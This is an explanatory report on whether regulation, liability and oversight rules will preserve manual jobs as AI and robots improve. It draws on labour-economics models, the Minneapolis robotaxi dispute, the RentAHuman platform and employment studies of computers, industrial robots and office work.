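# Automation, regulation and the demand for manual work

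## What the argument claims

In 2026 four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed that every self-driving taxi in the city carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", who would earn at least the minimum wage and sit within reach of the steering and brakes (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The council passed rules of this kind, but the mayor vetoed them. An attempt to override the veto on 15 October fell two votes short (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

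The proposal belongs to a wider debate about automation, the use of a machine or software to do a task that a person did before. Many people expect regulation, legal liability, duties of human oversight and plain paperwork to keep people in manual jobs such as driving, cleaning, building and caring well after machines are able to do the work. Some of them want that outcome, some fear it, and some merely forecast it. The reasoning runs through five claims:

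1. Automation leaves demand for manual work in place, or creates more of it.
2. Machines become able to do that manual work.
3. Rules make the machines costly to use, slow to win approval, or illegal.
4. Because of the rules, people stay in the jobs.
5. They stay long enough for it to matter.

Each claim can fail independently of the others. The claim about demand fails for an office cleaner if software does most of the office's work and the tenant gives up the lease. Nobody then needs the floor cleaned, so even a strict rule on cleaning robots doesn't save the cleaner's job. Farming is the large historical example of demand falling short. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a review of rival views on AI and jobs, Tawil (2026) notes that farm productivity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries outgrew demand so far that farm employment collapsed.

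If the claim that machines become able to do the work is false, the result is more confusing, because the conclusion can still be true. A roofer whom no robot can replace keeps the job, but not because of regulation. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) separates the two situations. Its "regulatory necessity" category includes India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, which requires a driver to have "effective control" of a vehicle at all times and which legal commentators read as ruling out driverless cars. Its "capability gap" category covers work that AI still does worse than people. An observer who only counts the people at work cannot tell which situation applies.

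Regulation can also favour automation. Indian law has banned clearing manholes and septic tanks by hand since 2013, and Chennai's water board has used sewer-cleaning robots since April 2024. It reported cleaning more than 5,000 manholes and storm drains in the first year. Although the robots work and the law bans the manual job, people still do it. Government data cited by Ravindran and colleagues show 498 deaths in sewer and septic-tank cleaning between January 2019 and June 2026. They attribute the robots' patchy spread to financing and operator training. They offer no measurement to support this interpretation, but it is hard to see how regulation of the robots could be the cause.

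Even a rule that holds back a machine may fail to keep people in their jobs. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, called the Minneapolis proposal a "de facto ban". If such a rule keeps the company away, the city's rideshare drivers keep their passengers. If the company comes anyway, with a monitor in each car, those drivers lose passengers and other people get the monitoring jobs, which may pay less than driving did. A law that let one person watch ten cars from an office would preserve roughly one job in ten. All three outcomes count as "keeping a human in the loop", but they affect current drivers very differently.

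### Delay and permanent protection

The last claim, about duration, contains two conclusions that people often confuse. The first is that rules will delay the loss of manual jobs by some years, and the second is that rules will keep those jobs for good. To support the first, it is enough to show that permission, or an affordable way to comply, arrives later than the machine. Supporting the second requires explaining why the rule would survive once the machine has a long safety record and its owners have money to spend on getting the law changed.

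Legislators have drafted both temporary and open-ended requirements for human operators. A Minnesota bill would have required a human operator while the state was still developing its policy, according to KAXE's *Self-driving car regulations stall in Minnesota House committee* (2026). A Boston proposal from October 2025 would have barred driverless cars until the city had studied the effect on rideshare drivers and set permit requirements, and even then would have required a human safety operator in each vehicle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). A rule without an end date can still be repealed, and councils repeal rules fairly often.

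Most forecasts predict only that automation will be delayed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that, in many cases, medical AI will take three to five more years to come into use after it matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings. It also cites experts who expect deployment of self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030. Claims that automation will be blocked permanently are rarer and have less support. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) describes an "impenetrable barrier to full automation" in parts of medicine. But its model estimates what will happen within one to three years, and it assigns zero automation to any activity where a failure could injure or kill, however capable the technology. Because the model assumes the barrier, it cannot be evidence that the barrier will last.

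Whether a delay in automation is long enough to matter depends on who is considering it. A ten-year delay lets a 57-year-old bus driver keep the job until retirement. A 25-year-old driver would still lose the job, but at 35, perhaps after a decade of learning no other skills. An economist forecasting national output over the next five years can treat the delay as permanent.

### Manual work and low-skilled work

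Manual work is done mainly with the body in a physical place. Low-skilled work needs little formal education or training. A cleaner's job is both, but some jobs fit only one definition. An electrician does manual work that takes years to learn, and data entry is low-skilled work that involves little physical effort.

The difference matters because software can take over some of these jobs far more easily than others. Gao and Huang scored 923 American occupations from 0 to 1 on how far language models and software agents could take them over, counting the risks of error against the technology. Data-entry keyers scored 0.65. Janitors and cleaners scored 0.01, as did electrical power-line installers, who need very different training. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both scored zero. These figures are a poor forecast because four language models supplied the underlying ratings, Gao and Huang chose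 the cut-offs, and the scores cover software, not cleaning robots. But they do show why "low-skilled jobs are at risk" and "manual jobs are safe" can both sound right when the speakers have different workers in mind.

"Low-skilled" describes the qualifications an employer requires, not how hard the work is for a machine. Robotics researchers have long observed that abstract reasoning is relatively easy for computers, while seeing, balancing and gripping are hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Folding a towel, for example, requires no diploma, but engineers have found it harder to automate than much of arithmetic.

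### Why machines that work go unused

Technical capacity is a machine's ability to do a task to the required standard, regardless of cost or legality. Adoption is firms' use of the machine in place of a worker, which may come much later. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the same distinction for an imagined economy in which computers, with robots where necessary, could do every kind of work. He argues that even there it may be better to leave some tasks to people, because computing power is finite and has more valuable uses.

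Whether a machine that can do a job is adopted also depends on whether using it is profitable and whether the law permits it. Regulation affects profitability as well as legality, because permits and insurance cost money. But at least four causes of slow adoption would exist even without regulation.

Cost is the plainest. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026)

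A survey of research on factory robots lists the high price of whole systems as a barrier to wider use. It adds that frequent product changes raise the cost of reprogramming, which hurts a workshop making forty brackets one week and sixty hinges the next far more than it hurts a car plant. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they often lack the expertise and money to fit AI into their existing work.

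A system can perform well on average and still be unreliable. Tawil points out that when a system gets 99% of its work right, a person may still have to check all of it, since nobody knows in advance where the errors are. The Swedish payments firm Klarna had a similar problem. Ravindran and colleagues recount that the firm announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. By May 2025, they write, its chief executive had conceded that the push had lowered quality and that the firm was recruiting people again. Although customer service is not manual work, the case is useful because no law forced the reversal.

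Firms also have to reorganise. In Tawil's account, factory owners needed more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity, although electric motors worked long before they had finished. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that adoption often requires spending on managerial know-how, restructuring and new processes as well as the technology. A hospital that buys a robot to carry linen may have to change its lifts, doors and shift rota.

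Customers may also prefer to be served by a person. Rogelberg cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. The poll is weak evidence of what people will do when a driverless ride is cheaper and already waiting, but a firm deciding where to launch will take their discomfort into account.

These causes usually act together, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of regulation. The three to five years for medical AI include clinical integration and physician training as well as regulatory approval. The experts who expect few self-driving vehicles in 2030 cite cultural resistance and infrastructure as well as regulatory pushback. The causes can also reinforce each other, as when passengers who are uneasy about self-driving vehicles vote for stricter rules. The effect of a rule depends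 on what firms would have done without it. A rule explains a job's survival only if a machine could have done the work and would have been worth buying without the rule.

### Four terms from economics

A task is a single piece of work with a definable input and output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A hotel cleaner changes sheets, scrubs a bath and notices that a guest has left a passport in the drawer. A machine may take over one of these tasks and leave the others. The job disappears only if too little work remains to fill a day.

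The wage is the price of an hour of work, such as $18 for a cleaner. A rule can protect the number of jobs without protecting the wage, as when a taxi driver becomes a monitor who is paid the legal minimum wage.

The labour share is the part of all income from production that goes to workers. If a café has $100,000 left in a year after paying for its supplies, and $60,000 of that goes to staff, its labour share is 60%. Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than they were before machines could do all work, yet the labour share falls towards zero because income from computing grows without limit.

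The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If the wages of kitchen staff rise by 1% relative to the cost of dishwashing machines, and restaurants respond by using 2% more machine time for each hour of human washing-up, the elasticity is 2. If firms cannot change the mix at all, the elasticity is 0. A conventional taxi, for example, needs one driver however expensive drivers become. A law requiring a person in every self-driving car brings the elasticity back to 0, even though the car no longer needs a driver.

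### Who uses the argument

People who agree on little else rely on versions of this argument. In Tawil's classification, optimists about jobs expect the obstacles to full automation to create lasting demand for human labour. Sceptics of rapid economic growth, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the large effects of AI to take decades, and the obstacles Tawil lists for this camp include unresolved liability and professional licensing. Labour advocates in Minnesota have pushed for a ban on autonomous vehicles until an advisory board has studied them, and for a human safety operator in every vehicle, according to Mass Transit's *Bill to smooth arrival of Waymo, other self-driving vehicles*. Critics of regulation accept much of the same mechanism but consider its effect a loss. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects to laws that ban or slow useful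 and even life-saving technology, and complains that the debate over driverless trucks has confused their safety with the separate question of jobs. Both unions and their opponents have reason to describe the effect of rules as large, since doing so helps them argue for or against those rules, so their agreement is weak evidence that the effect is large.

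## How automation can raise the demand for manual work

When a machine takes over a task, that task needs less human labour, but the product also becomes cheaper to make. Employers' total demand for labour may then fall or rise. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a model that separates the two effects and gives the condition under which total demand rises.

### The task model

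Production in the model is a list of tasks. Making shirts, for example, involves designing them, spinning yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping accounts and driving the finished shirts to a shop. Acemoglu and Restrepo rank the tasks by how large an advantage people have over machines, then draw a line across the ranking. Machines can do the tasks below the line, only people can do those above it, and automation moves the line up.

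They measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

wage bill = value added × labour share

A firm's wage bill is its value added (the value of its output minus the supplies it buys) multiplied by the labour share (the fraction of value added paid to workers). When a machine takes over a task, demand for workers in that task falls. This displacement effect always lowers the labour share. Automation also makes output cheaper, so people buy more of it, which raises value added and the demand for workers in the remaining tasks. This is called the productivity effect. The wage bill grows only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

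Suppose an industrial laundry has value added of $1 million a year and pays $600,000 of it in wages, a labour share of 60%. It buys folding machines, and the labour share falls to 50%. The wage bill stays at $600,000 only if value added rises by 20%, to $1.2 million. If lower prices attract enough hotels to raise value added to $1.4 million, the wage bill rises to $700,000, and the laundry may hire more loaders and van drivers even though it no longer needs folders. If value added reaches only $1.1 million, the wage bill falls to $550,000.

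The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a worker who folds laundry costs $20 an hour and a machine does the same folding for $19, the laundry replaces the worker but has almost no saving to pass on to its customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They argue that these machines threaten employment and wages more than highly productive ones do. By the same reasoning, automation is more harmful where wages are low, because replacing a low-paid worker saves little. They suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where middle-aged production workers are scarce, than in the United States. Many manual jobs pay badly, so the first machine that can do one of them may well be a so-so technology.

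New tasks counteract the displacement of workers by machines. While nineteenth-century machines displaced artisans, firms also hired machinists, repairmen and railway conductors, whose jobs had barely existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the demand for labour. By their estimates, it kept pace with displacement in the United States from 1947 to 1987 but was only half as large as displacement over the following thirty years. The new tasks don't have to be manual in their model, and the recent examples they give include app development and computer security.

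Automation in one industry can also move spending to another, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the composition effect. This happened in the United States, although demand for farm workers eventually collapsed. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labour, the labour share in farming, then a third of the economy, fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because activity moved to industry, which paid out a larger share of its income in wages, and because industry's own labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Much of the new work was also manual, though a displaced farmhand might have had to move to a factory town to get it.

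### Baumol's effect

The American economist William Baumol gave an influential account of which industries gain when spending moves in his 1967 article *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. He divided the economy into a sector where output per worker keeps rising and a sector where it hardly changes. Live music belongs to the slow sector because a half-hour piece for five players always takes two and a half hours of labour to perform. Both sectors hire from the same pool of workers, so the slow sector has to match the rising wages of the fast one. Its workers produce no more than before, so their output becomes more expensive.

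Automation can shift workers between jobs as well as change prices. Suppose 100 workers split evenly between making chairs and cutting hair, and each produces one chair or one haircut a day. Machines then raise a chair-maker's output to ten chairs a day. If people still want chairs and haircuts in equal numbers, about 9 workers now make chairs and 91 cut hair. The economy produces about 91 of each a day instead of 50, and a haircut costs as much as ten chairs. More people work as hairdressers and they earn more, though each still gives one haircut a day.

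The result depends on customers continuing to buy as the price rises. Baumol expected some activities with slow productivity growth to shrink or even vanish where customers respond strongly to higher prices. A household that hires a gardener at $20 an hour may pave over the garden if the rate rises to $60.

Baumol's division between sectors with fast and slow productivity growth also doesn't match the division between mental and manual work. Productivity has grown slowly in teaching and legal advice, much as it has in cleaning. His effect favours manual workers in particular only if machines raise productivity faster in mental work than in manual work such as lifting, cooking and wiring.

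### When thinking becomes cheap first

Recent price trends point that way. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, has been halving about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, which works out at one halving every thirteen years or so. Kording and Marinescu, one of them an AI specialist and the other an economist, describe total output with a formula that has two inputs:

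Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, P is physical input (such as hands, vehicles and tools), and I is intellectual input (such as planning, design and diagnosis). The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of physical input. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). The inputs are interchangeable when r = 1 and complements when r is negative, in which case a lot of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

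With a = 0.5 and r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2PI/(P + I). The return to P, which is the extra output per unit from adding a little more physical input, is 2I²/(P + I)². In a competitive market, a unit of physical input earns this amount.

| Physical input (P) | Intellectual input (I) | Output (Y) | Return to a unit of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
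| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 |
| 1 | grows without limit | approaches 2 | approaches 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.33 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.22 |

A tenfold increase in intellectual input raises output by only 82%, because intellectual input cannot replace physical input, which becomes a bottleneck that limits total output. An architect's office that can draw ten times as many houses still has to wait for the same bricklayers to build them. The return to a unit of physical input more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.65, while the return to a unit of intellectual input falls from 0.5 to less than 0.02.

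People who used to earn their living by thinking will then look for physical work. If they double P to 2, the return to physical work falls from 1.65 to 1.39, still far above the original 0.5. But this result depends on the tenfold rise in I. If AI is a so-so technology that replaces the thinkers without producing more thinking than they did, I stays at 1, and their arrival lowers the return to 0.22. With P at 2, intellectual input has to double before physical work pays as well as it did at the start.

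Some of the return to P goes to people other than manual workers. When building work becomes scarce and expensive, the owners of cranes, vans and land collect part of the gain.

### Why wages might rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu add workers who can move freely between physical and intellectual work. Physical input comes from labour and equipment, and intellectual input comes from labour and AI. Their physical sector is wider than manual work, since it includes any job that requires a person to be present, such as surgery or classroom teaching. They then raise the share of intellectual tasks done by AI from none to all, while holding the stocks of equipment and AI fixed.

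In the main simulation, wages rise at first and then fall. Each newly automated task goes to AI, which is plentiful, so intellectual output grows and physical labour becomes more valuable. Later, additional intellectual output adds little because physical input limits total output. Meanwhile, people leaving desk jobs move into a physical sector that has no more trucks or kitchens than before. Wages start to fall when automation raises the share of workers in physical jobs by a larger percentage than it raises total output.

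The later fall in wages is sensitive to the model's parameter values. Kording and Marinescu took the elasticity between physical and intellectual input, 0.6, from research on machinery and labour in American manufacturing. But they chose the weight of physical input in total output and the weight of equipment within the physical sector to illustrate a rise and a fall. When they raise the weight of physical input from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. With r = −1, the value in the table above, wages dip late but end higher than they began. With r = −0.1, they end far lower.

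The results also depend heavily on whether the amount of AI is held fixed. In another set of simulations, AI takes over all intellectual tasks within five years while the amount of AI keeps growing. If that amount doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly, but they don't fall unless physical and intellectual products are also good substitutes, as when people swap restaurant meals and live classes for something on a screen.

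The levelling off is harder to avoid. As long as the two inputs are complements, cheap thinking can raise the pay of physical workers only up to a ceiling, like the 2 in the table. Further gains have to come from better equipment or better ways of doing the physical work. In the model, all workers also earn the same wage, and an accountant can become a plumber without retraining. In practice an accountant would need years to qualify, so plumbers would keep a premium for longer, while the accountant would compete for jobs that need little training.

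### Bottlenecks that machines eventually reach

Restrepo considers such bottlenecks in an imagined economy where machines can eventually do all work. He defines bottleneck work as work without which the economy cannot keep growing. Either the amount of this work expands or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, and delivering goods, all of which involve a lot of manual work. He calls all other work supplementary. The economy can keep growing without more of it, and its price need not soar. Hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

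Restrepo finds that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may continue to work alongside them. If a fixed number of people did all the building while computers expanded everything else, building would become ever more valuable compared with other uses of computing power. At some point it would be worth diverting computing power, and the energy to run machines, into building. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

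Computing costs then cap pay. If a machine can reproduce an hour of a roofer's work with $40 of computing power and energy, no roofer can earn more than $40 an hour for long. Until a machine can do this, a roofer can earn a large premium, because nobody else can supply work that the economy badly needs. If a shortage of computing power was holding automation back, the premium shrinks gradually until wages settle at the cost of the machine. But wages can drop suddenly if automation was waiting on a working method and someone finds one.

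Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, tries to estimate the timing of this effect by assuming that physical tasks take far more computing to automate than cognitive ones. In the model, half of output depends on cognitive work and half on physical work. Reproducing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computing operations, while an hour of physical work takes 10^21, ten million times as many. The economy starts with 10^22 operations a year, and this total grows by about 22% annually. Bara counts a kind of work as automated once the total is large enough to reproduce a billion hours of it. Cognitive work reaches this threshold after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those two points, workers as a group keep about half of all income.

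The eighty-year gap follows from the assumptions about how much more computing physical work needs than cognitive work and how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Kording and Marinescu's fast scenario, the gap would shrink to about 12 years. The dates are even less certain because they also depend on the assumed amount of work. A billion hours a year is the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a workforce a thousand times larger would delay both dates by about 35 years. The example also appears to contain a unit error. Bara's introduction gives 10^22 operations *per second* as the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, but the example uses the same number for a whole year. Correcting only this would make cognitive work automatable from the start and physical work automatable after about six years.

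The calibration therefore doesn't indicate when machines will take over manual work. Bara's more useful result is that if an essential physical task can never be automated, however much computing is available, labour's share of income settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero as in Restrepo's model. Such a task is hard to name, however, because the human body already shows that a physical system can do the work.

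### People directed by AI

If AI makes cognitive work cheap before robots become capable, there may be a period when software plans physical work and people carry it out. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this "AI-directed human labour". Workers might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them as they go. It could tell a new electrician which cable to test next. The same system could redesign the workflow of a whole factory or coordinate many crews on one building site.

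Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three factors: about 2 for bringing ordinary workers close to the level of the best, about 3 for doing the same with firms, and about 2 for people moving from mental to manual jobs. They call their work a rough research note, and the estimate is probably too high. Studies of mostly manual jobs find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, but some of that advantage comes from strength, health and experience, which guidance through an earpiece cannot supply. The best firms are also likely to have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of the same gains twice.

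Even a much smaller gain would affect pay, and the effect would depend on whether the gain came from better workers or from more of them. In the two-input example with I at 10, if physical input doubles because twice as many people do the work, each earns 1.39. If it doubles because the original workers become twice as productive, each supplies two units and earns 2.78. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work might rise in this period, but they are unsure because so many people could move into that work. They add that pay might become more equal if AI directs workers' movements, because one worker could then replace another more easily, and that the higher productivity might come with some loss of freedom for workers.

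A small version of this labour market already exists. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) search for people, post tasks and pay for the results. Semafor lists offers of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington and $75 an hour to deliver CBD gummies. In one case an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to bring beer when supplies ran low.

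Far more people have signed up to RentAHuman than there are tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings with places for 12,049 workers on 20 February 2026, when the platform reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't say how many tasks have been paid for.

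The listings offer little evidence of paid work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, on 31 May. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of them, and only 378 of the 779 required any physical action. The platforms labelled 676 of the requesters as human and only 72 as agents or bots, though nobody had verified the labels. The audit could not observe payments. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed in Mehta and Deshkumar's February data, 35 showed no worker hired. To complete one listed task, one of the two researchers followed an Instagram page and sent in a screenshot, but received nothing. A WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour had also earned nothing after two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

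RentAHuman shows that software can hire people for physical errands. According to the founder's profile in *RentAHuman*, a page published by the company's investor Y Combinator, it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. That is four cents per user per month, and it is the company's revenue, not the workers' pay. So far, RentAHuman is better evidence of how many people want such work than of how much work AI will create.

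### Would AI soon build better robots?

One objection is that an AI good enough to replace engineers and managers could also design robots, so physical work would not stay scarce for long. RentAHuman offers some support for this, since Y Combinator's page lists recording household chores for robot training among the tasks people have done through the site. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) describes a staffing app that also pays people to wear a camera while they work, because robots cannot learn hand movements from the internet. Some of the new demand for manual work therefore comes from companies that want recordings they can use to automate it.

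Davidson and Hadshar accept that robots will eventually outperform the best human manual workers at every task, but expect a delay. Data on physical tasks are expensive to collect, whereas office work is already recorded in documents. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, but it would need years to manufacture millions of robots. The most recent doubling in the world's stock of robots took six years. With abundant AI for cognitive work but today's physical technology, they tentatively estimate a doubling time of about a year. A tenfold increase would take 20 years at the slower pace and a little over three at the faster one.

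Estimates of robot prices also vary widely. Kording and Marinescu describe a long decline that is now slowing considerably, while Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that costs recently fell by 40% in a year. Kording and Marinescu's wage forecasts cannot show whether robots will raise the demand for manual work, because they assume that machines are poor substitutes for people in physical work. In their model, extra equipment always makes manual workers more valuable. This is true of a better crane on a construction site, but not of a robot that can do the construction crew's job.

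The objection therefore allows for a period of high demand for manual work but limits how long it could last. It also suggests that high demand would encourage the automation that helps to end it. If pay for physical work triples, as in the two-input example, so does the amount a firm would save in wages by automating that work. Investors would then have a strong reason to fund robots for the jobs that had become most valuable, unless regulation or some other obstacle kept those robots out.

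## Measured effects on manual and low-paid jobs

The models above can predict either a rise or a fall in the demand for manual work, depending on the numbers used. Past data are mixed too. In the United States, low-paid service jobs grew fastest in places where computers could take over the most work, but industrial robots reduced both jobs and pay in factory areas.

### Computers and the growth of service work

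Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, studied 722 local labour markets across the mainland United States between 1980 and 2005. They measured how much of each area's employment was routine at the start. Routine tasks follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down, as in bookkeeping, typing and repetitive assembly. Areas with more routine work adopted computers faster, lost more of their routine jobs, and had faster growth in low-paid service jobs such as cleaning, cooking, security and childcare.

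Nationally, service jobs grew from about an eighth to about a fifth of the hours worked by people with no more than a high-school education. Pay in these jobs also rose faster than in other low-skilled work. Autor and Dorn argue that computers could take over payroll but not cleaning, and that customers did not readily accept more goods in place of services. Clerks and machine operators without degrees therefore moved into service work, where demand was strong enough to support wages, although a payroll clerk who became a cleaner may not have felt better off. This is the best historical evidence that automation can create low-skilled manual work.

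The pattern was weaker in Britain. *Impact of Robots and Artificial Intelligence on Labor and Skill Demand* (Lábaj, Oleš and Procházka, 2024) reviews a study by Salvatori of British employment up to 2009. High-wage occupations gained 80% of the employment share that middle-skilled occupations lost, leaving at most a fifth for low-paid ones. Salvatori attributes most of the change to the growing number of graduates, not to technology.

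### Industrial robots

Robots that weld, paint and pack compete directly with manual workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American local labour markets that were more and less exposed to robots after 1990. It estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

If 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate means roughly 3.3 fewer jobs per robot. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a higher figure of 5.6 workers per robot. That roughly matches the top of the 2017 working paper's range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points.

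The total effect was small because there were few robots. American factories had about one robot per thousand workers in 2007, four times as many as in 1993, according to MIT Sloan. The 2020 estimates imply that this increase lowered the employment rate by about 0.15 percentage points and wages by about 0.3% over fourteen years.

The robots probably caused these losses. The areas that later had the most exposure were not already following different trends before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effect was distinct from those of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other information technology. The national total is less certain because a comparison between areas cannot directly measure a benefit that reaches all of them, such as cheaper cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that the net effect is hard to measure.

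European results are milder. Lábaj and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jestl of robots and employment in EU regions from 2001 to 2016. Robots reduced employment in local manufacturing but increased it in other industries, so the effect on total employment was weak. Kariel (2021), also in their review, found a similar pattern in the UK, where robots replaced workers in some manufacturing industries while service employment rose. These findings fit the composition effect described earlier. But a region's total employment can hold steady even if older manufacturing workers lose their jobs and younger people take the new service jobs.

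### Different machines, different workers

Lábaj and colleagues also ran their own test for the UK, with separate measures of exposure to robots and to AI. For each occupation, they counted the patents from 1980 to 2020 whose text closely resembled the official description of its tasks. A patent for a welding arm, for instance, would add to a welder's exposure to robots.

Exposure to robots was highest among people who had not finished school and fell steadily as education rose. Exposure to AI was highest among graduates and rose with pay. Machine operators, drivers and skilled metal and electrical workers scored high for robots, while scientists, engineers and customer-service staff scored higher for AI. Care workers scored low for both. So did many cleaners and postal workers, possibly because their workplaces are too irregular for machines. Robot exposure was therefore highest in the middle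 of the wage range rather than at the bottom, even though it was highest among the least educated.

These results help to explain why computers and robots had such different effects. Computers took over desk work and left manual workers with their tasks, whereas robots took over manual tasks.

The UK study also tried to measure the harm from robots and AI, using changes in the wage bill (total pay) from 2012 to 2017 and from 2017 to 2022. Within the same industry and broad occupational group, 10% more exposure to robots was associated with 0.27 percentage points less wage-bill growth over five years, compared with 0.43 points for AI. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and the two exposure scales differ too much to conclude that AI did more harm.

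Lábaj and colleagues interpret the results as a net fall in the demand for labour across the economy, but their method doesn't support that. It compares occupations within an industry, so it removes any gain across the whole industry that came from cheaper products. The study is better evidence of who is exposed than of how much total demand changed. The data also end in 2022, just as chatbots were coming into wide use.

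### The missing office jobs

By late 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. This figure comes from a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly cut white-collar jobs by not hiring, rather than by dismissing people. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it barely changed across the whole economy.

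The difference in entry-level hiring is better evidence of an effect of AI than the 1.5 million figure, because it compares industries that use AI heavily with the rest. The 1.5 million is the gap between actual employment and an extended trend line, so it includes the effects of anything that moved employment off that trend after 2019. The researchers cite higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as factors. The timing is another reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and business services from late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared.

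Other data suggest a smaller effect. Bloomberg's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, totaling about 10 million jobs, that government statisticians had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Growth at the overall rate would have given them about 100,000 more jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties mainly to weak hiring overall. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale still found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment.

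### The "blue-collar boom"

Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, compared the unemployment rates of different groups of Americans with each group's own history since 2003, using data up to July 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 who never graduated from college had rarely been lower. Among graduates of the same age, it had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession. More physical occupations tended to have lower unemployment relative to their own past rates.

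That comparison measures only improvement, and graduates could still find work more easily. Among people aged 25 to 54, unemployment averaged 2.7% for those with degrees and 4.7% for those with only a high-school diploma.

The gap also began narrowing long before generative AI. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that it had shrunk steadily since the 2008 financial crisis for people aged 22 to 27, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Unemployment gap between high school, college graduates nears 40-year low*. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* attributes part of the decline to young people without degrees leaving the labour force, so that part may not reflect better job prospects. Leaving the labour force lowers the unemployment rate because only people who are looking for work count as unemployed. If 70 out of 100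 young people have jobs and 10 are looking, the rate is 12.5%. If five of those ten stop looking, it drops to 6.7% although nobody has found a job.

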